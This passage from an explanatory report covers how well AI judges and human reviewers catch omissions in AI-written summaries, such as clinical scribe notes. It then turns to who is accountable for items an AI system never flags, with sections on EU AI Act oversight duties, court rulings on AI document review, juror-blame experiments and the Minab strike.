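| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6% |
| o3-mini | 60.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.4% |

Ordinary file-comparison software would find every missing line, but it doesn't work on summaries because they reword the original. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code.

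Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism language models use to relate one part of a text to another. Attention needs something in the text to connect to, and an omission leaves nothing there. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, performance improved by 35.7% on average. This supports their explanation, although the markers also make the task easier by showing where to look. Reviewers can't use this remedy because they would have to find the omissions before they could mark them.

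Fox and colleagues tested AI judges on clinical notes. They built 500 pairs, each with a complete note and a copy containing one planted error. In 298 pairs the copy left out a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it added or changed one. They measured how often a judge scored the faulty copy below the complete note, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. They tried eight versions of a judge with a GPT model from OpenAI and repeated two with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

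| Judge | Added or changed content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT model, eight versions | 0.79 to 0.94 | 0.50 to 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, two versions | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.55 to 0.68 |

In real use, a judge sees one note and has no complete copy to compare it with. In this setting, the GPT version that caught the most omissions flagged 42% of the notes that had them, but it also flagged 32% of the complete notes. The best version that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones. Gemini did better, and one version caught about 20% of the notes with omissions while wrongly flagging fewer than 4% of the complete ones.

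The obvious remedies didn't help much. Fox and colleagues told the judge to check for completeness as well as accuracy, asked it the same question eight times, and used software to improve its instructions. These changes mostly made the judge flag more or fewer notes of both kinds. Giving one GPT version much more room to reason raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, still far below its score on false statements.

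### Checking fact by fact

A judge does better when it has specific facts to look for. Fox and colleagues therefore replaced the open question "Is anything missing?" with a list of narrow ones. Their method has five steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note. It finds about 39 per consultation.
2. A model removes duplicates and unsupported items, then grades how much it would matter if the note lacked each remaining fact.
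3. For each fact, a model decides whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all.
4. A model looks again for any fact that seemed to be absent.
5. The system flags the note if a fact graded critical is still absent, and names that fact.

A person can do the same thing by hand. Suppose a surveyor dictates these remarks after visiting a flat:

> The roof dates from 2019 and looks sound. There is damp in the back bedroom, probably from a blocked gutter. The boiler works, but its last service was in 2021. The owner told me that the kitchen ceiling came down in March after a leak upstairs, and that nobody has fixed the leak. I couldn't test the electrics because the fuse box was locked.

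An AI system produces this summary for a buyer:

> The flat is in reasonable condition. The roof dates from 2019 and is sound. The back bedroom has some damp, probably from a blocked gutter. The boiler works. The kitchen ceiling came down in March after a leak upstairs.

The summary reads well, and nearly everything in it comes directly from the surveyor. The reviewer lists the facts in the surveyor's remarks and grades them before reading the summary, then checks the summary for each one.

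| Fact in the surveyor's remarks | Importance | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| The roof dates from 2019 and looks sound | Minor | Yes |
| The back bedroom is damp, probably from a blocked gutter | Important | Yes |
| The boiler works | Minor | Yes |
| The boiler's last service was in 2021 | Important | No |
| The kitchen ceiling came down after a leak upstairs | Important | Yes |
| Nobody has fixed the leak | Critical | No |
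| The surveyor couldn't test the electrics | Critical | No |

The summary fails because it leaves out two critical facts. Limiting each row to one fact matters. If the reviewer had written a single row for "leak above the kitchen", the summary would have passed on that row, and the buyer would have assumed the leak was in the past. The opening claim that the flat is in "reasonable condition" needs a separate check, because the surveyor never said it and a list of missing facts won't reveal an addition.

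How the reviewer uses the answers also matters. Averaging them would hide most omissions, because one missing fact out of about 38 hardly changes the average. In Fox and colleagues' test, complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with a planted omission contained 92.9%. A rule based on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions when the cutoff was set to flag 2.1% of complete notes. Flagging any note missing a critical fact caught 20.6%, using the same answers and with the same false alarm rate.

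### Results of fact-by-fact checking

Fox and colleagues also tested a cheaper method, in which a single long prompt tells the model to list the facts and check them in one go. Software that automatically rewrites prompts produced these instructions, which worked only when the model had plenty of room to reason. The model scores the note out of 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag. The results below come from the larger test set, and those for the single prompt use the majority result of three runs.

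| | Separate steps | Single long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged wrongly | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost of one run on one note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its grade | A score |

Both methods clearly beat the ordinary GPT judges, but they miss most omissions. Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 notes, and 200 of them have an omission like those in the test.

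| | Flags | Flags that are right | Notes passed | Passed notes with an omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 71 | 49 | 929 | 151 (16%) |
| Single long prompt | 124 | 74 | 876 | 126 (14%) |

A note that passes the check still has a 14% to 16% chance of having an omission, down from 20% before the check. A flag is well worth investigating, but a clinic that let doctors skip the notes that passed would leave most of the omissions in place.

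The rates also come from tidy test material. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 real notes from the three commercial scribes, 87 of which had a confirmed omission. The separate steps caught 51.7% of those and flagged 22.4% of the others. The single prompt caught 85.1% and flagged 44.2%. Some of these apparent false alarms may have been correct, because real notes leave out many small things that the original reviewers had let pass. After Fox and colleagues reset the single prompt's cutoff on the real notes, it caught 32.2% of the confirmed omissions and flagged 5.2% of the other notes. An organisation would have to set the cutoff using its own documents.

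Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, and they designed the method they recommend. They have released the test pairs and prompts, so others can repeat most of the work. Their results predate the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

### Omissions that a fact list doesn't catch

Both methods almost always miss an omission when the fact is absent from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. A doctor might leave penicillin off the allergy list but mention the allergy when explaining the choice of antibiotic. Of 57 such notes, the separate steps flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. The omission is less serious because a careful reader can still find the fact, but a pharmacist who looks only at the allergy list won't. A narrower question might help, such as "Does the allergy list include penicillin?" Fox and colleagues suggest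 scoring each section separately but haven't tested it.

The rule misses other omissions because of how the facts are graded. When Fox and colleagues widened it to include facts one grade below critical, it caught 59.0% of the omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the complete notes. A good summary deliberately leaves out many moderately important facts, so widening the rule involves the same tradeoff as setting a threshold.

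Reviewers also disagree about what is critical. Two advanced models that graded the same details without guidance agreed only slightly more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models given a written guide to the grades reached 0.66. A physician on the research team later reviewed ten facts that the system had treated as critical. The physician rated only one as critical when grading blind and six after seeing more context, but considered all ten clinically relevant. An organisation should therefore write down what its summaries must always contain, with examples, before anyone starts checking.

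A fact-by-fact check also misses anything the source left out. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, interpreters made nine omissions in simulated consultations. One AI scribe carried six of them into its notes, and another carried seven. A checker who compared those notes with the interpreter's English would not catch these omissions. Someone who understands both languages would have to listen to the recording to find them.

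The recording or transcript may no longer exist by the time someone wants to check it. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* reports that no common standard governs how scribe vendors handle audio and transcripts. It also points out that clinicians don't say all their reasoning aloud, so even a perfect transcript is incomplete. Before signing a contract, buyers should find out how long the vendor keeps the source material and whether the buyer's own reviewers can see it.

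### Whether a second model is an independent check

A second model adds little as a checker if it overlooks the same facts as the first. Suppose a consultation contains 100 important facts and the model that writes the note leaves out ten. The second model checks the note against its own list of facts. If that list misses a tenth of all facts, independently of the first model's omissions, it will probably include about nine of the ten. But the first model may have left those facts out because it gives facts of that kind little weight. A second model with similar weightings might leave six of them off its list, and it can't check the note for a fact that isn't on the list.

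In Fox and colleagues' tests, the listing step recovered 646 of the 650 known facts in consultations the team had written, but it did worse on real recordings. The first version of the listing prompt produced lists with serious problems for 19 of 57 recorded consultations, partly because it turned garbled speech into confident statements. Several revisions reduced that number to 4. Switching from a GPT model to Gemini didn't remove the weakness on omissions, which suggests that models from different companies share at least some blind spots.

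Language models that judge text also tend to favour their own output, so a model that checks its own summary may be too lenient. Using a different company's model is a sensible precaution, though it doesn't guarantee independence.

Adding more checkers doesn't necessarily lead to more checking. People tend to do less about a problem when others could deal with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. A team of AI agents might behave in a similar way. Instead of asking every agent to review the report, an organisation that uses several could give one of them a written list of required content and the sole job of finding omissions.

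Naito (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Flow-by-Flow*, which is that an AI checker can make mistakes, so somebody has to verify the checker too. A person who approves a document because an untested checker passed it is vouching for something nobody has reviewed. An organisation can partly answer this objection by testing the checker. It can take summaries that people have confirmed are complete, delete one fact from each, and count how many the checker flags. It can also run the checker on the original summaries to count false alarms.

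The deletions need care because a document can state the same fact more than once. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 44% of their attempts failed verification, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. A tester who skips that verification may blame the checker for passing a summary that still contains the fact.

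### When an AI checker is worth using

The strongest argument for AI checkers is that people can't check everything. If a person needs ten minutes to compare a note with its transcript, 1,000 notes take 167 hours. Checking the same notes with AI would cost about $450 using the separate steps, or about $140 using three runs of the single prompt. Human checking can also use up the time that AI drafting was supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians concluded that editing AI drafts may take physicians longer than writing the replies themselves.

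Human reviewers don't necessarily do better. In the studies Fox and colleagues collected, they caught between 25% and 92% of errors, depending on the task and on whether they had the source beside them. The AI methods' 24.6% and 36.9% are close to what the physicians achieved with the drafted messages. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but an AI checker doesn't have to be very good to improve on a tired reviewer who doesn't open the transcript.

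Boredom also doesn't affect software when it checks hundreds of notes. The ordinary GPT judges gave the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time. But a consistent checker also repeats its mistakes, which is probably one reason asking eight times helped so little.

The separate steps also tell the reviewer which fact to look for. A doctor who is told "clindamycin allergy not recorded" can check the note in seconds, while one who is given a score of 9 out of 10 has to reread the whole transcript. The separate steps flagged 45 of the real notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of those, the named facts included the one that reviewers had confirmed as missing. The single prompt would save the clinic money on the check, but its doctors would need more time to review each flag.

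An AI checker makes most sense as an addition to human review. Doctors who know that a checker has already passed a note may read it less carefully because of automation bias, so it is safer for them to review the note before seeing the checker's flags. Nobody seems to have tested this order for written notes.

People should also check a random sample of the summaries that the AI passed, making their own list of facts from each source. If 60 such summaries contain no critical omission, the organisation can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the passed summaries have one, assuming the reviewers would have recognised it. The sample measures how often the whole process fails, but it gives little assurance about any particular summary. Where a single missing fact could do serious harm, as in a discharge summary for a patient who takes a dozen drugs, a person should check that summary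 against its source.

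## Who is responsible for the items nobody looked at

When a system misses something and nobody reads the item, it can be hard to say whose mistake it was. The vendor built the software, a manager accepted the default threshold, and the reviewers handled every flag they received. An organisation can settle this in advance by naming the people who decide what goes unread. The law is only partly useful here, because most rules on human oversight concern the decisions a system proposes.

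### Four roles to assign

| Role | What this person does | What this person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold owner | Chooses the score above which the system flags an item, and signs for the expected misses | Test results on local cases |
| Auditor of unflagged items | Draws the sample, has people read it and reports the estimated misses | Access to every unflagged item, and a different manager from the threshold owner |
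| Person who can halt the system | Suspends it or sends its work back to people | Authority to act at once, and a plan for the backlog |
| Recipient of miss reports | Logs each miss, finds out what the system did with the item and tells the other three | A channel that staff, customers or patients can use |

The threshold owner should be someone who is accountable for the harm a miss causes, such as a screening programme's clinical director. In the running example, keeping the threshold at 60 instead of 40 means 3,200 fewer reviews and 60 more misses. Having the owner sign a statement of those numbers makes it much harder to treat the choice as just a technical setting.

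The auditor needs to be independent of the threshold owner because the audit may show that the owner chose badly. A small firm can't fill four posts, but one person could both set the threshold and have the power to halt the system, as long as someone else does the audit.

An organisation can halt a system more easily if it has agreed beforehand what would justify doing so. If an audit of 7,600 unflagged items allows three misses, the organisation should put in writing what it will do after a fourth. It might lower the threshold, have people read one type of item, or switch the system off. Switching it off takes staff, because a hospital that had been leaving scans unread, as in the AITIC trial, would need radiologists to read them.

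The person who notices a miss, such as a call-centre worker or an oncologist, usually doesn't know what the AI did. Whoever receives the report of a miss should first check whether the item reached the system, since fixing a lost file is different from fixing a low score.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that companies asked to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can't show whether the person it names had time to read anything.

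### Records that let an outsider reconstruct a decision

Suppose a woman has a mammogram in March 2026, the AI gives it a low score, and nobody calls her back. In January 2028 a doctor diagnoses breast cancer. An investigator would need to know:

- whether the scan reached the AI and received a valid score
- the score, the software version and the threshold on that day
- whether a person read the scan, for how long, and whether that person had already seen the AI's result
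- who approved the threshold, and on what evidence
- what the latest audit of unflagged scans had found, and what anyone did about it.

Many organisations could answer only part of this. Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, writes that when someone challenges a past decision, most US health insurers can show that a person looked at it and can cite today's grounds for it. Far fewer can produce the data, rules and AI recommendation as they stood at the time. She wrote the article for CureIS Healthcare, a vendor, and gives no figures, but the problem is plausible because databases normally overwrite old values. Her remedy is to keep dated versions of the data, policies and rules, searchable by decision. An organisation has to start doing this before a dispute, because it can't reliably rebuild the old state afterwards.

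Knight is concerned with recommendations that a reviewer approved. Unflagged items need the same record. At one kilobyte each, records for the 98,200 unflagged items in the running example would take up only about 100 megabytes. The organisation should also record how it drew each audit sample, so that an outsider can check that nobody picked the easy items.

### Whether the law reaches unflagged items

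| Rule or guidance | Status | When it expects human involvement | Does it reach items the system passed over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | While a high-risk system is in use | Only through general monitoring |
| European Data Protection Supervisor's paper | Advice, published in 2025 | Mainly before a decision takes effect | Partly, through sampling |
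| SCHUFA ruling | EU case law since 2023 | When a score largely determines a decision about someone | Perhaps, if passing over someone counts as a decision |
| Arizona HB 2175 | In force since July 2026 | Before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary | No |

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The amendment also weakened a duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

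The amended Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers (the companies that develop a system) to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it for anomalies, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

Monitoring for anomalies could include auditing unflagged items, but the article doesn't say so. The power to override an output helps only a person who sees it. A "normal" label on a scan is an output, and a radiologist who reads the scan can reject the label. If the scan goes to nobody, nobody can override the label or remain aware of automation bias.

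The article's most specific check applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration and border control. If the system fails to recognise a person it was meant to find, there is no identification to confirm, so the rule requires no check.

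Deployers, the organisations that use a system, have separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents first to the provider and then to the authorities. These duties cover misses only after somebody has discovered them.

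Deployers must keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, with a minimum of six months. A deployer that kept them for only six months would have deleted the log of the March 2026 mammogram long before the diagnosis. For screening, a suitable period has to cover at least the interval between two appointments, which is three years in Britain.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out a mismatch between these two articles. The provider has the duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, who controls the workload, training and working conditions. They argue that a provider can't comply just by adding a warning to the manual, since the Act demands effective oversight, and that deployers plausibly share the duty.

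They also doubt that anyone could easily enforce it. One bad decision rarely proves bias, and in many fields nobody knows what the right decision would have been. They suggest that the most practical evidence is an expert's review of the records, including time stamps that might reveal inattention, but an item that nobody opened has no such time stamp.

### Signatures that don't count as decisions

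The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) offers practical advice on overseeing automated decisions and says it isn't interpreting the law. Much of it warns against assuming that a human in the process will catch the errors. For example, Poland's employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

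The paper focuses on oversight in real time, when a person can still stop a decision. It comes closest to addressing unflagged items when it discusses sampling. When there are too many decisions to check, people can review a representative subset, but harm may already have occurred by then, and errors outside the sample can go unnoticed. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where risk is high or the system's confidence is low, ensuring the sample represents different groups, and feeding the findings back into the system and the training. This advice is sound if some of the sample still comes from items the system did not flag.

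The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise neither company would have been responsible for the automated scoring, since the bank didn't calculate the score and SCHUFA didn't refuse the loan.

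The same reasoning might apply to some misses. When a screening programme lets a low AI score determine that nobody reads a woman's scan, that score is arguably an important decision about her. The court wasn't asked about such a case, and the argument doesn't extend to a discarded email, which involves no decision about the person who needed it as evidence. The legal right to contest an automated decision is also of little use to a patient who doesn't know there was anything to find.

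### Arizona's rule on insurance denials

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires a health insurer's medical director to review each denial individually before the insurer refuses payment, or advance approval, for care it considers medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. An earlier version would have banned using AI for such denials. The enacted text doesn't mention AI, so the same rule applies to a recommendation from software, a nurse or a consultant.

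The law covers only what the insurer proposes to deny. If a system wrongly clears a claim for unnecessary treatment, no one has to look at it. This is defensible because a wrongful denial can leave a patient without care, while a wrongful approval mainly costs the insurer money, and insurers have their own reasons to audit what they pay. But the law also leaves out denials on other grounds, such as a finding that the patient wasn't covered on that date.

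The law also doesn't say how long a review should take. If an insurer proposed 300 such denials a day and each review needed ten minutes, a day's reviews would take 50 hours. Knight reads the law as requiring insurers to be able to show who decided, with what information and why. That would be useful, but the enacted sections contain no rule about records.

### The LinkedIn ruling

In a US lawsuit, each side has to hand over relevant documents that the other requests, a process called discovery. Each side searches its own files, so only it can see the documents it leaves out. Two federal rulings in the summer of 2026 dealt with how much the other side may find out about those documents.

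In the first case, *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers accuse LinkedIn of monopolising a market. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) describes the company's method. LinkedIn would run 25 search strings over the files of 19 employees, then let Relativity aiR, the language-model tool, make the final decision on each document found. People would check samples from each category of decision.

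The subscribers objected that a relevant document containing none of the search terms would never reach the AI. They asked the court to order LinkedIn to run the tool on all the files and to disclose its elusion estimates, its document error rate and the number of people checking the AI. LinkedIn answered that it had already disclosed more than the two sides' agreement required and that processing everything would be disproportionate. The files of two employees alone came to about 800 gigabytes. DLA Piper (2026) notes that nobody challenged the use of the AI tool itself.

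Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all of these requests. She found that the subscribers had not shown the search strings were too narrow, but she ordered the two sides to discuss them. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her two reasons for refusing the elusion estimates. First, the agreement required LinkedIn to disclose only that it would use technology-assisted review, the established name for software that sorts documents by relevance, and she treated aiR as a form of it. Second, courts disfavour "discovery on discovery", meaning inquiries into how an opponent searched, unless the requesting side can point to a specific deficiency. The subscribers had pointed only to the number of documents under review, 204,444.

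Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) argues that she was right, because a language model is just another tool in a process lawyers already know how to validate. Toal and colleagues add that LinkedIn's method was defensible because of the process around the tool, including sampling. There is also a practical argument that if every litigant could demand an audit of the other's search, disputes about searches could cost more than the case itself.

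The subscribers need evidence that documents are missing before they can obtain the figures that would best show whether any are. They might find a gap in other ways, such as an email that refers to a report nobody produced, but that depends on luck. LinkedIn also described its sampling without giving the results, so the subscribers know that LinkedIn had run a check but not what it found.

Litigants can avoid this by agreeing on disclosure early. ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) contrasts the ruling with *James v. Cerebras Systems*, a case in the same district in which the two sides agreed to share their AI prompts, validation calculations and elusion rates. They also agreed that if one side used two filters in a row, the other could sample what they excluded. LinkedIn and its subscribers negotiated their agreement in 2023, before such tools were in common use,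 and never updated it.

### The three-strata ruling

On 19 August 2026 a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled on validation in *In re Class Action Settlement Administration Litigation*. Berman's *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* explains that both sides had already agreed to an elusion test, which checks a random sample of the documents that reviewers coded non-responsive, meaning not relevant to the request. The plaintiffs also wanted samples of the documents coded responsive and of those excluded during collection, before anyone reviewed them.

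The court refused both. It reasoned that lawyers must certify that what they hand over is complete, and that rereading the responsive documents can reveal only irrelevant documents, not missing ones. It considered a second test of the excluded documents duplicative because the two sides had already agreed to sample them before the review began. The plaintiffs replied that the first test would show whether the search terms worked, while a test at the end would show whether the whole process had. The court answered that nothing in the later review could affect documents that never entered it, but acknowledged that other courts disagree. Berman adds that a bad result so late might force the defendants to collect and review everything again.

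The ruling treats sampling rejected documents as part of ordinary practice, which is good news for anyone worried about misses. Its reasoning about the other two groups is weaker. The court said lawyers must keep their false-negative rate within acceptable limits, but calculating that rate requires knowing how many relevant documents the review found. Suppose reviewers code 10,000 documents responsive and estimate 1,000 misses from the elusion test. Recall is 91% if all 10,000 are really relevant, but 83% if only half are.

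A second check of the excluded documents can also catch relevant ones that reviewers could not have recognized the first time, because they learn about a case as they read. If they discover halfway through that "catering" means bribes, their judgments about the early sample are out of date.

### Doubts about validation statistics

Some critics think courts rely too much on these numbers. Cameron, in *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, attacked a mock trial held at an industry conference in 2026, before the LinkedIn ruling. Andrew Peck, the former judge who wrote the first opinion approving technology-assisted review in 2012, found generative AI review defensible on the basis of its recall and precision. Cameron objects that these figures measure whether the tool retrieved the right documents, but not whether its summaries are faithful, whether its reasons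 for withholding a document are correct, or what its choice of themes kept lawyers from seeing.

He also complains that the profession is relying on AI to check its own work. He cites Maura Grossman, a leading researcher on document review, who says lawyers have deployed AI without independent validation. Researchers had compared the older tools in blind public tests before courts accepted them, and Cameron says there is no equivalent for generative AI.

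Recall can't assess summaries, so the first objection is right about them, but it matters less when the tool only sorts documents. The complaint about AI grading its own homework applies if the AI's vendor or another model judges the sample, but not if qualified people read a random sample without seeing the AI's decisions. Even then, courts should ask whether the sample included documents that people had rejected, which the elusion test in the Redgrave study left out.

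### How jurors assign blame

When a radiologist and an AI both miss something, the patient may sue the radiologist. US adults judged such cases in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Each of the 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AZmed, which sells radiology AI, reports the results in its post *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*.

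| What the AI did | Held the radiologist liable for the bleed | Held the radiologist liable for the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants blamed the radiologist less when the AI had made the same mistake. When the researchers also disclosed the AI's false omission rate (another name for the elusion rate), the share siding with the patient fell from a half to a third in the case where both the radiologist and the AI had missed a brain bleed.

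Some organisations may hesitate to measure their misses for fear of creating evidence against themselves. This result suggests the fear may be exaggerated, at least for the individual reader. A hospital that knew its elusion rate and did nothing about it might get less sympathy, but the experiment didn't test that.

A follow-up experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the order of reading affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Of these, 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The AI had found the bleed in every version, so the experiment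 doesn't show whether reading twice would also reduce blame for something that both the radiologist and the AI missed.

Michael Bernstein, who worked on these experiments, said in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading twice takes longer but is likely to lower legal risk, and that each practice has to weigh the two. Reading twice may protect the radiologist better than the patient. In the Milan experiment, radiologists who made a decision before seeing the AI's rating went along with a wrong rating almost as often as those who saw it first.

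These incentives would give radiologists a strong legal reason to follow the AI's flags and a weaker one to search where it flags nothing. But the participants judged short written cases individually, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate. Neither experiment included a case in which no person had opened the scan. A patient's lawyer would then have no reading to criticise, and would presumably blame whoever decided that such scans could go unread.

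### The Minab school strike

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 produced a much graver dispute over responsibility. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes how Maven, software company Palantir's targeting system, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

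Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, The Next Web reported. He also said he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at the same time, so the rate alone doesn't prove that anyone rushed. If the account of outdated intelligence is correct, more time with the same file might not have helped, because the file would have lacked the fact that mattered. A reviewer would have needed a recent image or another source.

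The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The public still doesn't know whether the software proposed the school as a target, what the people who approved the strike could see, or who received the warnings. The records described earlier should answer these questions, and without those records it is hard to assess whether AI caused the strike.

### Whether oversight rules only move the blame

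Critics of human oversight rules argue that the rules mainly give organisations someone to blame. The reviewer signs, the system keeps running, and when harm follows, the organisation can use the signature to show that a person was responsible. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the reviewer's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS notes that investigators also faulted Uber's design for doing too little to keep the driver attentive. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not the company. The EDPS argues that after a failure, an organisation should ask why the system produced more alerts than a person could handle before it asks why the person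 missed one.

Defenders reply that responsibility changes how people work if it comes with time and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier list accountability for outcomes among the factors that affect automation bias, and cite an experiment from 2000 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. In a simulated flight task, people showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

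Good oversight depends heavily on what people are held accountable for. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, their targets rewarded the number issued, and many approved them without a proper review.

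Expertise and authority don't guarantee thorough checking either. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who supervise AI coding agents. The developers had the skill to look more closely, but they settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for example by treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Most of them worked at one large technology company, so other workplaces may differ.

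The evidence therefore supports the critics where a rule only names a responsible person. The defenders have a laboratory experiment and a plausible argument, but nobody seems to have run a workplace trial that gave some reviewers time and authority and compared how much they missed with what other reviewers missed.

Nobody can fairly blame a reviewer for an item the system never passed on, so the greater risk with unflagged items is that no one answers for them. Naming a threshold owner and an auditor is unlikely to create scapegoats if those two people control the threshold and the audit. Their targets need the same care as those of the Robodebt staff, because an auditor whose bonus depends on a low elusion rate has an incentive to overlook missed items.
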